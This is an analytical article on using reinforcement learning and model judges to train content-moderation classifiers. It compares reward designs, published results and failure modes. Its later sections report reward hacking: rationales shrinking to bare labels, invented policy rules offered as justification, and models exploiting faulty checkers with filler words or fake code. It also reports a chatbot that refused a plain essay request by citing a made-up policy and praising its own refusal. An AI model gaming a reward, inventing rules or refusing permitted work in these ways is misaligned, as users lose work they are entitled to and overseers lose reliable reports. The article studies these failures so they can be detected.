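When a reward adds up scores between 0 and 1, a right label always earns at least as much as a wrong one if accuracy has at least half the total weight. Accuracy has a quarter of the weight in Meta's reward and half in a worked example from OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. The model in that example has to say whether a fictional company's security rules cover a question, and explain why. A fixed check scores the label, and a judge's score for the explanation makes up the other half of the reward.

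Multiplying scores protects the label more strongly than adding them. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank Capital One, multiplies the judge's score for the reasoning by the score for a correct decision. In the simplified version in the last row of the table, a wrong label scores zero, however good the argument for it. The drawback is that a careful wrong answer and a careless one both score zero, so the model can't learn from the difference between them.

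Kazemi Rad and colleagues also calculate the advantage for each part of the reward separately before combining the results, so that the part with the widest spread of scores doesn't dominate. If the four parts still had equal weights, the full answer with the wrong label in the example above would still score higher. Its relative lead would grow, because separate scaling would amplify the judge's fairly narrow range of scores.

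Meta's equal weights can be defended. A well-argued wrong answer stops being rewarded as the model improves, because its advantage depends on the rest of the group. If the other three rollouts all had full reasoning and the right label, the wrong one would receive an advantage of −1.7 instead of +0.2. Liu and colleagues also found that the reward for correct labels rose quickly and levelled off, while the rubric score kept rising for most of the training. Once most rollouts have the right label, they differ mainly in their reasoning, so the model can still learn from the judge's score.

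The risk is greatest on posts where the model never finds the right label. The accuracy score is then zero for every rollout and cancels out, just as the format score did. Training then makes the longest and best-argued wrong answer more likely, unless the judge spots the mistake. Liu and colleagues report results only for equal weights, so their study doesn't show whether a larger share for accuracy would have worked better.

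Researchers also disagree about how to score length. Meta's target range guards against empty rationales but also rewards text that an easy post may not need. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which presents a model for moderating text, images, video and audio, describes a reward that works in almost the opposite way. It favours short reasoning when the answer is right and ignores length when the answer is wrong. This saves computing time on easy items, which make up most of a platform's traffic.

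### What the judge added at Meta

The best test of the judge's contribution is a comparison on Task1, in which Liu and colleagues added the length score and then the rubric score to a simpler reward. All the models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures the effect of the extra scores, not of reinforcement learning itself. The ranges are confidence intervals.

| Model | Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | Interval for F1 |
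|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Accuracy and format | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.41–0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | With length | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.38–0.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | With length and rubric | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Accuracy and format | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | With length | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.44–0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | With length and rubric | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.70 |

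F1 rose by 12 or 13 points in total. For Qwen 3, all of the gain came with the judge. For Qwen 2.5, 7 of the 13 points came from the length score and 6 from the judge. The length score is a word count that takes almost no compute, so a team could have gained those 7 points without a judge.

The judge most consistently improved precision, which rose from 0.41 to 0.54 in one model and from 0.45 to 0.54 in the other. Of every 100 posts the first model flagged, about 59 were mistakes without the judge and about 46 with it. That is a real improvement for users, but a platform could hardly let a model remove posts by itself when nearly half of its flags are wrong.

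The intervals overlap in both models, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though overlap doesn't rule out a gain. The models presumably labelled the same test posts, so a post-by-post comparison could detect a difference that the separate intervals don't show, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison. F1 rose in both models, which makes a chance result less likely, though both come from the same family and worked on the same task.

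On Task3, adding the rubric score to the accuracy and format scores raised PRAUC by 4%. PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all possible thresholds. The result supports rewarding intermediate steps, but it is weaker evidence for having a model judge them, because the rubric's answers in that test could be checked against human annotations.

Reinforcement learning seems to work here largely by making the model choose better among answers it could already produce. On Task2, Liu and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per post from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning. A single answer was right 72% of the time, and at least half of the 32 answers were right for 77% of posts. After reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 82% and 83%. One answer from the final model was therefore more reliable than a majority of 32 from the earlier one, and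 sampling more answers from the final model hardly helped.

### A hundred times fewer labels?

The study's strongest argument for reinforcement learning is that it needs fewer labels. Liu and colleagues trained one set of Qwen 2.5 models with supervised fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data and another with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for Task1 and 200 for Task3) often matched or beat fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Expert reviewers at Meta produce only a few hundred labels a week, so this could save a platform many months.

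Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning worked best when the amount of fine-tuning was moderate. Reinforcement learning usually added 5 to 15 percentage points of R@P90 (recall at 90% precision) when a model had first been fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled answers, but it added little after fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues think that so much imitation makes the model stick to familiar ways of reasoning and less able to find better ones.

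They put the saving at 10 to 100 times. The larger number depends on a second experiment, in which they looked for the most useful training examples. Qwen 3 answered each of 677 examples six times. The team called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement if the answers were mixed. They then trained the model on different subsets:

| Training examples | Number | F1 | PRAUC |
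|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 disagreements worked as well as training on the full set, which is about 11 times larger. Multiplying this by the earlier tenfold saving in examples gives a saving of roughly 100 times. But the two savings were measured on different models, and the second experiment included no model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Nobody directly compared reinforcement learning on 61 examples with supervised fine-tuning on 6,100, so the hundredfold figure is an extrapolation and has less support than the tenfold one.

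The printed sizes don't add up either. Liu and colleagues report 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy ones, which total 703 instead of 677. The figure of 601 equals 677 minus the 76 hard examples, so either the easy group or the disagreement group is probably 26 too large. If the error is in the disagreements, there were only 35 of them. The paper also states that removing hard examples consistently improved performance, but in its table F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.86.

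Liu and colleagues don't explain why Qwen 3 reaches an F1 of 0.87 on Task1 here but at most 0.61 in the comparison of rewards. The interval around 0.87 is also far narrower, from 0.86 to 0.89, which suggests a larger test set. If that test set also contained a greater share of violations, the same model would have a higher F1, as in the invented example with the 50% base rate.

It is nevertheless plausible that disagreements are valuable, given the formula for the advantage. If all rollouts for an easy post have the right label, their accuracy scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The gap between the disagreements (0.88) and the easy examples (0.79) is also much wider than the intervals around those figures. A team can find disagreements among unlabelled posts by running the model several times, then ask experts to label only those. It would still need a representative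 labelled set for testing.

### Settings that mattered more than the reward

The results depended heavily on training settings such as the effective batch size, which is the number of samples that contribute to one update of the model. On Task1, increasing it from 128 to 1,024 raised R@P90 from 0.18 to 0.81. R@P90 reached 0.85 at 2,048, with no further gain at 4,096. Averaging over more samples makes the direction of each update less subject to chance.

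The number of rollouts per post had a similar effect on Task1. The score was 0.17 with 8 rollouts, 0.31 with 32 and 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On Task2 it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 over the same range. Liu and colleagues don't name the measure, but it is probably R@P90. The two settings may partly overlap, because more rollouts per post also means more samples in each update unless the team uses fewer posts.

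These differences are much larger than the gain from the judge. A team comparing a judge-based reward with a simpler one could easily reach the wrong conclusion if it used a small batch for only one of them. The drop from 0.65 to 0.55 also gives an idea of how much results can vary when the reward stays the same.

The judge has to score every rollout, which limits how many can be used. With 64 rollouts for each of 677 examples, one pass through the data requires 43,328 judgements, and more if the judge scores each criterion separately. Training on fewer, better-chosen posts therefore reduces the number of judgements needed as well as the number of labels.

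Liu and colleagues present their recipe as a way to build classifiers that surpass average human performance and approach expert accuracy, but none of their tables or figures measures how human moderators perform. They compare models with each other, using expert labels as the reference, and the best F1 in the comparison of rewards is 0.61. To support the claim, they would have to ask ordinary reviewers to label the same test posts, then score the reviewers' and the models' labels against the experts' labels.

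### Kuaishou's larger gain

BLM-Guard, Kuaishou's moderation model for advertisements, improved more when its developers added a judge. Yang and colleagues first trained it with supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples. To make each example, software compared 16 frames from a video with descriptions of seven kinds of risk, such as false marketing, and picked three revealing ones. A much larger model then wrote an analysis of the pictures and speech, identified any possible violation and its cause, and gave a final decision.

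The reinforcement learning also uses GRPO, with a reward that combines three scores. The first gives the model 1 point for correctly naming both the risk scenario and the exact type of violation, or half a point for the scenario alone. The second gives 1 point for a correct format, and the third is the judge's score for the rationale. A scenario and a type are harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer, so even without the judge's score, this reward contains more information than Meta's accuracy score.

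| Training | Scenario and type both right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.3% | 0.882 | 0.853 | 0.867 |
| With rule-based rewards | 80.1% | 0.915 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| With the judge's score as well | 91.4% | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.969 |

Adding the judge raised F1 by 7.5 points, nearly three times the gain from the rule-based rewards. But this judge is given the reference labels and awards full marks only when the conclusion is also right, so its score is partly a second reward for the right label. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra weight on the label rather than from better reasoning. Yang and colleagues could have tested this by training a model with double the rule-based reward and no judge, but their comparison doesn't include such a model.

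Yang and colleagues also report that the consistency of the rationales rose from 0.781 to 0.845. A model based on GPT-4o assigned these scores by checking the rationales against moderation principles, much as the judge did in training, so BLM-Guard may have learned to write rationales that such a judge scores highly. The F1 figures don't have this weakness because they depend on labels, not on the quality of the rationales. However, Yang and colleagues built the test set themselves and give no confidence intervals.

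BLM-Guard's results for harmless advertisements are hard to interpret, because the model correctly classifies 98.6% of them in one part of the results and only 78.1% in another. The difference would matter a great deal in use. If 10% of all advertisements broke the rules and the model caught 96% of those, about 88% of its flags would be correct with the first figure, but only about 33% with the second.

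The two companies also treat difficult examples differently. Yang and colleagues at Kuaishou sampled several answers to each training item and collected the items that the model always got wrong, whereas Liu and colleagues at Meta recommend removing such items. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* supports Meta's approach, on the grounds that a model can't improve on a task it never gets right. BLM-Guard's half points may explain why the hard examples were still useful to Kuaishou, since a model that never finds the exact violation can still earn some credit for the right scenario and improve from there.

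### Training on the label alone

OpenAI's work shows how much a developer can improve a moderation model by rewarding labels that match those of experts, without scoring the rationale. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard with the general gpt-oss models on which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard. In the main test, a model receives several moderation policies at once and gets credit for a text only if it labels the text correctly under every policy. The table's other two columns give F1 on public datasets.

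| Model | Correct under all policies | OpenAI's 2022 dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column look low because a model must label a text correctly under every policy to get credit for it. If a model was right 86% of the time under each of five policies, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used.

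Training raised this score by 13.8 points in the larger model and 11.5 in the smaller one, and both then scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking. Gains on the public datasets were smaller, between 2.5 and 4.2 points. OpenAI's own test may favour models trained to reproduce the judgements of OpenAI's experts. Or it may simply be better at testing whether models can follow several sets of rules, which the public datasets hardly require.

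Meta trains its model to write rationales that the judge scores highly. OpenAI says it did not directly optimise the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, because it wants developers to see how the model reaches a decision. Unrewarded reasoning is less likely to be tailored to a judge's scoring, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that differ from those in the prompt. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same model and data.

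OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the rules, which fits Meta's results. In both cases, the reasoning model's advantage is largest when labels are scarce and shrinks as they accumulate. A platform with a stable rule and years of reliable decisions may do better with an ordinary classifier. A platform that has just rewritten a rule would have more reason to choose reinforcement learning, because few of its labels reflect the new version.

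Several projects from 2026 also reward a model for its labels without judging its rationale. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) rewards a model for correctly labeling images as safe or unsafe under various policies. *RePolicy* (2026) adds a score for choosing the right policy from a library before the model decides on a label. A fixed rule checks this intermediate step, since the developers know which policy applies.

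*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a different project from Capital One's despite the name, trains a model to check AI agents' actions against rules written by the user. The model must list every rule an agent has broken, and the reward gives partial credit. If an agent breaks rules 3 and 7, naming both earns 1, naming only rule 3 earns 0.33, and naming only rule 5 earns −0.5. This makes a lucky guess less likely and gives the model a graded score without needing a judge, but the reward doesn't check whether the model's explanation is true. The 4-billion-parameter version was 89.3% accurate on the team's own test, compared with 67.3% for DynaGuard, a comparable model. On another test, DynaBench, it scored 71.8%, below DynaGuard's 74.2%.

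A platform could use the same kind of reward for content moderation by asking experts to record which rule a post breaks, as Meta's human reviewers already do. The reward would work less well for posts that break no rule, such as the woman's video, because a model that overlooked the slur would also give the correct answer, an empty list. The platform could reduce that problem by also checking intermediate answers, such as whether the user is quoting someone.

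### Is the rationale worth its cost?

Judging rationales makes sense only if writing them improves the model's decisions or helps people check those decisions. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured the effect on decisions. Their model can decide immediately, reason about every policy in its prompt, or reason only about the policies it treats as difficult. They train this last ability by having the model decide the same case with and without reasoning. The reward is highest (+1.5) when reasoning corrects a wrong decision and lowest (−1.25) when it spoils a correct one.

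| Mode | Average F1 on six tests | F1 on unfamiliar policies | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 89.3 | 86.6 | 2.6 seconds |
| Reasoning on every policy | 89.7 | 88.2 | 11.6 seconds |
| Reasoning where needed | 90.3 | 88.2 | 7.5 seconds |

Reasoning improved the average by no more than a point and took about three to four times as long. It helped more with policies the model had not seen in training. In the same tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did best at its low reasoning setting, with an average F1 of 90.5. At the high setting, F1 fell to 82.0 and the time rose from 8 seconds to 63.

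Most of these tests are harmful requests to chatbots, which a model can often recognise without working through a list of exceptions. Rationales may matter more for posts like the quoted slur. Still, the results suggest that a platform should measure how often reasoning improves a decision before paying for a judge to grade all of it.

### A gain in production, and how long it lasted

SafetyKit, whose moderation tool helped label the training data for CoPE, is one of the few businesses with a published result from live use. It trained a model on content moderation policies using OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, which lets customers supply their own examples and scoring rules. According to VentureBeat, the model's F1 rose from 86% to 90% in production. The service charged $100 per hour of training, plus the cost of any OpenAI model used as the judge.

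Neither the size of the test nor the exact reward is public, so we can't tell how much of the four-point gain came from a judge. A new model can also provide a similar gain without any training by the customer. On a customer page, OpenAI (2025) reports that SafetyKit switched to GPT-5 within days of its release and gained more than 10 points on its hardest image tasks. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a specially trained model can quickly lose its advantage.

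SafetyKit's method also depended on a service that is now closing. The fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned version, and existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. A company in SafetyKit's position keeps its labelled examples and scoring rules, but to use them again it has to train a different model elsewhere or test whether a newer model needs the training.

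## How can training against a judge go wrong?

Before Liu and colleagues at Meta added a judge to their reward, they used only fixed checks, mainly whether the label was correct. During training, the models' rationales shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many ended up as a short or empty explanation followed by "true" or "false". A bare label received the same reward as a careful argument for that label, so the models had no incentive to keep writing explanations.

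Liu and colleagues treat this length collapse as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. The models' performance soon stopped improving. Staff also can't use an empty rationale to find out where a decision went wrong, though a platform that wanted only labels might welcome the saving in computing time.

Length collapse also makes a model look more truthful than it is. The measured rate of factual errors fell as the rationales shrank, because shorter rationales contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Suppose a 250-word rationale makes ten statements about the moderation policy and a 50-word one makes two. If one statement in ten is wrong, the average number of errors per rationale falls from 1 to 0.2, although the model is no more reliable. Measuring errors per statement would correct for this.

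### Correct labels with untrue reasons

Liu and colleagues tracked two kinds of error in the rationales. In an instruction error, the model misreads the task or invents part of it. In a factual error, it misstates the policy or makes a claim that nothing in the prompt supports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both kinds, and a model specialised in detecting unsupported claims also checked for factual errors.

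The type of error that increased depended on how training began. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to a general model, instruction errors increased, with rationales that went off topic or ignored the required steps. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand kept the rationales orderly, but factual errors became more common. The models wrote plausible arguments for the correct label that had no basis in the policy. For the woman's video, such a rationale might reach the right label by stating that the policy permits slurs in videos about personal experiences, when the policy has no such rule.

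Training with reinforcement learning alone needed the fewest labels, but it damaged instruction-following the most. A platform that chooses it to save on expert labels may therefore get rationales that its staff can't use.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were writing justifications to fit the label instead of reasoning towards it. That is a reasonable reading of the errors, but neither grading tool measures how a model chose its label. A model could also choose the label for good reasons and then describe them badly.

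### Confidence scores near 0 and 1

Writing a rationale first also makes it hard to set a useful threshold on the label's probability. The rationale has usually stated the conclusion before the model reaches the label, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 posts, 75 of which break the rules, and gives each a score of 0.99. Any threshold then keeps either all 100, for a precision of 75%, or none. If the scores varied more, a threshold of 0.9 might keep 60 of the violations and only 5 of the permitted posts, for a precision of 92%.

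*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found the same problem in a safety model trained by supervised fine-tuning, without a judge or reinforcement learning. At a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe items, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning but only 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved overall accuracy. The researchers also interrupted a model after each word or word fragment of its reasoning and measured the probability it assigned to "unsafe". For one harmless message, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

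One remedy is to sample several rationales and average the scores. The score after a single rationale is the probability of a violation *given that rationale*, while the platform wants the probability given only the post:

P(violation | post) = Σ P(rationale | post) × P(violation | post, rationale)

If five of eight rationales for the woman's video lead to a score of 0.99 and three lead to 0.01, the average is 0.62, which correctly marks the case as doubtful. On Meta's Task2, averaging four or more rationales raised R@P90 (recall at 90% precision) by up to 0.05. But using a single randomly sampled rationale instead of the model's most probable one already raised it by 0.03, so averaging itself may have contributed only about 0.02.

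Asking for a second decision helped far more. The model gives a first label after its rationale, answers some narrow questions, such as whether the post contains a link, and then gives a final label. Engineers use the probability of the final label. On Task3, R@P90 rose from 0.05 to 0.59, and PRAUC, which summarises precision over all thresholds, rose from 0.77 to 0.89. The second decision adds only a few words to each output, so it takes much less compute than sampling several rationales. Liu and colleagues report this comparison for just one task, so other platforms would need to test the method on their own content.

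Chegini and colleagues found another solution, which is to combine the scores from runs with and without reasoning. This kept most of the strengths of both. Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked badly. On several datasets, no threshold that met the 1% limit caught any violations.

### A judge that errs at random

A judge can bring back longer rationales, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it passes or fails each answer, with a reward of 1 or 0, and its verdict is wrong at random with probability e. A good answer then earns 1 − e on average and a bad answer earns e. The difference between them is what the model learns from:

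(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With an error rate of 10%, the difference is 0.8. At 40% it is 0.2, and at 50% it is zero, so the judge's verdict carries no information. Above 50%, the difference is negative and training favours bad answers.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) extends this to judges that make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a judge accepts a share *a* of bad answers and rejects a share *b* of good ones, the difference in average reward between good and bad answers is 1 − a − b. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the same judge does more harm late in training, when more of the answers are good. If *a* and *b* are both 20%, the gap in advantage between good and bad answers shrinks by 40% when half of the answers are good and by 59% when 90% are.

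In this theory, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as the difference stays positive. Real training runs stop before learning reaches that point. Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. When 1 − a − b was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were rejections of good programs and 14.6 if most were acceptances of bad ones.

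### A judge that misreads one kind of post

Judges rarely make their mistakes evenly across all content. Consider an invented judge that handles ordinary posts well but usually treats a quoted slur as an attack, even when the user quotes it to condemn it:

| Kind of post | Share of posts | Judge's error rate | 1 − 2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 10% | +0.80 |
| Quotes abuse to condemn it | 5% | 80% | −0.60 |
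| All posts | 100% | 13.5% | +0.73 |

GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same post, so for the woman's video the judge's score pushes the model towards the wrong reading, and more training strengthens the mistake. This happens even though the overall error rate of 13.5% looks acceptable.

A separate check on the label can counteract this. In Meta's reward, the label and the judge each count for a quarter. For posts that quote abuse, a correct label would add 0.25 and this judge would subtract 0.15 on average, so the correct answer would still score 0.10 higher than the wrong one. For ordinary posts, it would score 0.45 higher. The model could still learn to leave the video up, but from a much weaker signal. If the human reviewers who supplied the reference labels had also misread quoted slurs, both scores would reward the wrong answer.

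### Mistakes that a model can exploit

An error that affects only a minority of answers can still ruin training if the model can learn to trigger it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to a perfect checker for sums. In one test, the faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. In another test, the checker accepted any answer that contained "python". The model began to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

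A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but the imitation code replaced the working. A moderation judge that passed any rationale mentioning the exception for quoted abuse could cause either outcome. The model might mention the exception on every post without changing its decisions, or it might start applying the exception to every post and leave real attacks up.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When the checker refused every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their survey: whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how common the error is at the start. Most of that evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

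Model judges face this risk because they tend to be lenient. In one experiment in the survey, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. Most exploits are less obvious. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different companies re-marked the answers but had no influence on training.

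The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training. When this judge newly credited a criterion, the whole panel rejected the credit 39% of the time early in training and 65% of the time by the end. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly credited answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied what it required, or addressed the right topic without making the required point.

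One criterion in the invented rubric for quoted slurs makes the first of these mistakes more likely. To earn its three points, an answer must check both the user's purpose and whether she endorses or adds to the attack. A lenient judge might give all three points to an answer that checks only her purpose. Splitting the criterion in two would make that harder.

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The rubric for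 quoted slurs has the same imbalance, since only one of its ten points depends on not inventing facts or rules.

### When the judge knows the answer

Yang and colleagues at Kuaishou trained BLM-Guard with a judge that receives the reference labels before it scores a rationale. The judge doesn't have to solve the case itself, so a persuasive argument for the wrong label is less likely to fool it.

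However, a judge that is given the reference label may also accept a poor argument for it. If the label says that the woman's video is permitted, the judge may accept a rationale that cites an invented exception for personal stories. Training would then teach the model to argue convincingly for a label, whether or not the policy supports the argument. In live use, where there is no reference label, the model may defend a wrong label just as convincingly, and a human reviewer may believe it.

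Yang and colleagues' consistency scores can't rule this out, because they came from a judge much like the one used in training. A stricter test would be to remove the label from each rationale and ask a person or an unrelated model which label the argument supports. Another would be to delete the caption's statement that a stranger shouted the slur. If the model's rationale still described the woman as quoting someone, it would not depend on that evidence.

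### Reasoning judges and an invented policy

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, to test whether judges that reason before they score are harder to fool. They are a different team from the one behind Meta's moderation study, although most of them also worked at Meta. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and had it score chatbot answers from 0 to 9. Then they trained smaller Qwen judges to give the same scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

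The team used the judges to train three small chatbots for up to 1,200 steps, then had gpt-oss-120b score their answers to about 1,000 new prompts. Almost every chatbot eventually got close to the maximum score from its own judge. The table compares these scores with gpt-oss-120b's. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the chatbots |
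|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, not copied | 0.86 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning copied | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it either, nor did a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training was a poor guide to the quality of the chatbots it would produce. The 14B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but produced chatbots that gpt-oss-120b scored lower.

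When the researchers read the answers of a chatbot trained against reasoning judges, they found that it had learned to refuse requests. Until then, the judges had appeared to solve the problem. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the chatbot, which was based on Meta's Llama 3.1, replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then printed a false end-of-answer marker, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. It followed this strategy consistently in more than 100 outputs the researchers checked.

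The trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote that model's instructions to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the same chatbot scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8%. This version had learned to add false requirements to the user's request that only its own answer met.

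The smaller judges that copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably picked up its weaknesses too. A chatbot that learned to fool one of these judges would also fool gpt-oss-120b, which would explain why the scores kept rising only with judges that had copied the reasoning. If so, the scores rose because the judges were similar, and the rise isn't evidence that the answers were good.

A moderation judge has some protection that these judges lacked, because it can compare a rationale with the real policy and a fixed check can score the label. But a rationale could still contain a misquoted rule or praise for its own reasoning, and a judge that accepts such claims would reward it.

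### Which remedies work?

Mixing the judge's score with fixed checks limits the damage, since a model can't earn full marks with a wrong label. Meta's mixed reward also improved F1, but F1 measures the labels, so the gain doesn't show that the reasons became more truthful. A length score doesn't check truthfulness either, because it rewards the number of words, whatever they say. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a model gains less from a fixed template written to satisfy all of them.

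Testing with a separate judge can reveal problems that the training score doesn't show. Mahmoud and colleagues used a separate panel for this, and its marks agreed with human experts' marks about as well as experts in similar studies agree with each other. But judges from different companies can share weaknesses. The invented policy, for example, fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that their combined votes gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

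People can notice a strange answer that every judge accepts, which is how they found the invented policy. Even a small sample helps. If a trick appears in 5% of rationales, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one example. If it appears in 1%, the chance is 63%. Rare kinds of content need their own samples. If one post in twenty quotes abuse to condemn it, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five such posts, too few to show how the model handles them.

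Automated audits could extend this reading to more outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that plants biases in a judge to study when models exploit them, and a tool that searches the outputs for signs of exploitation. In an experiment of this kind by Gupta and Joshi, models exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing tool with no access to the judge detected all six cases.

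Once an audit finds a trick, developers can retrain the judge to reject it. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, retraining reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred before. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Developers therefore have to keep retraining the judge as the model finds new weaknesses, though this evidence comes from a single pairing of model and judge.

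Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this at every tenth step prevented most of the lasting harm from mild faults, but preventing a collapse required doing it at every second step. The nearest equivalent in moderation would be to have experts grade rationales during training. With 64 rollouts for each of Meta's 677 examples, grading even a tenth of the rationales would mean reading more than 4,300, which would take several months at the rate Meta's experts produce labels.

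## How is agreement with human moderators measured?

Researchers have a moderation model and people label the same posts, then compare the labels. The agreement score depends on who the people are, which posts they label and which statistic the researchers use, so one model can have several very different scores.

### Who the humans are

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) ranks the image-sharing platform's labellers by trustworthiness. Policy experts, who write the rules and decide how to interpret them, are at the top. Below them are highly trained specialists, then experienced reviewers who oversee others. Ordinary reviewers and language models are at the bottom, but they supply far more labels at a much lower cost.

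The meaning of agreement depends on which group of moderators the model is compared with. A model that agrees with front-line reviewers mostly reproduces current practice, including any habits that policy experts would count as mistakes, such as removing posts that quote slurs.

Some platforms, such as Reddit and Mastodon, leave much of the moderation to volunteers. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that standards there vary a good deal between communities, so a model that agrees with one forum's volunteers may disagree with another's.

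Researchers outside the platforms pay annotators or label the posts themselves. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets using Twitter's definition of hate speech, with three people labelling each tweet. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, co-authors labelled the posts. Outside researchers usually have only the published rules, and they may not see the account history or conversation that a platform's reviewers can look up.

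### How experts build a test set

Pinterest calls its expert-labelled test set a golden set, and its staff extend it in rounds:

1. Software collects candidates from user reports and from samples of what people see on the platform.
2. A small model estimates from each candidate's image how likely it is to belong to the existing set. Unlikely candidates get priority, because they represent content that the set lacks.
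3. Specialists label the chosen items and settle disagreements.
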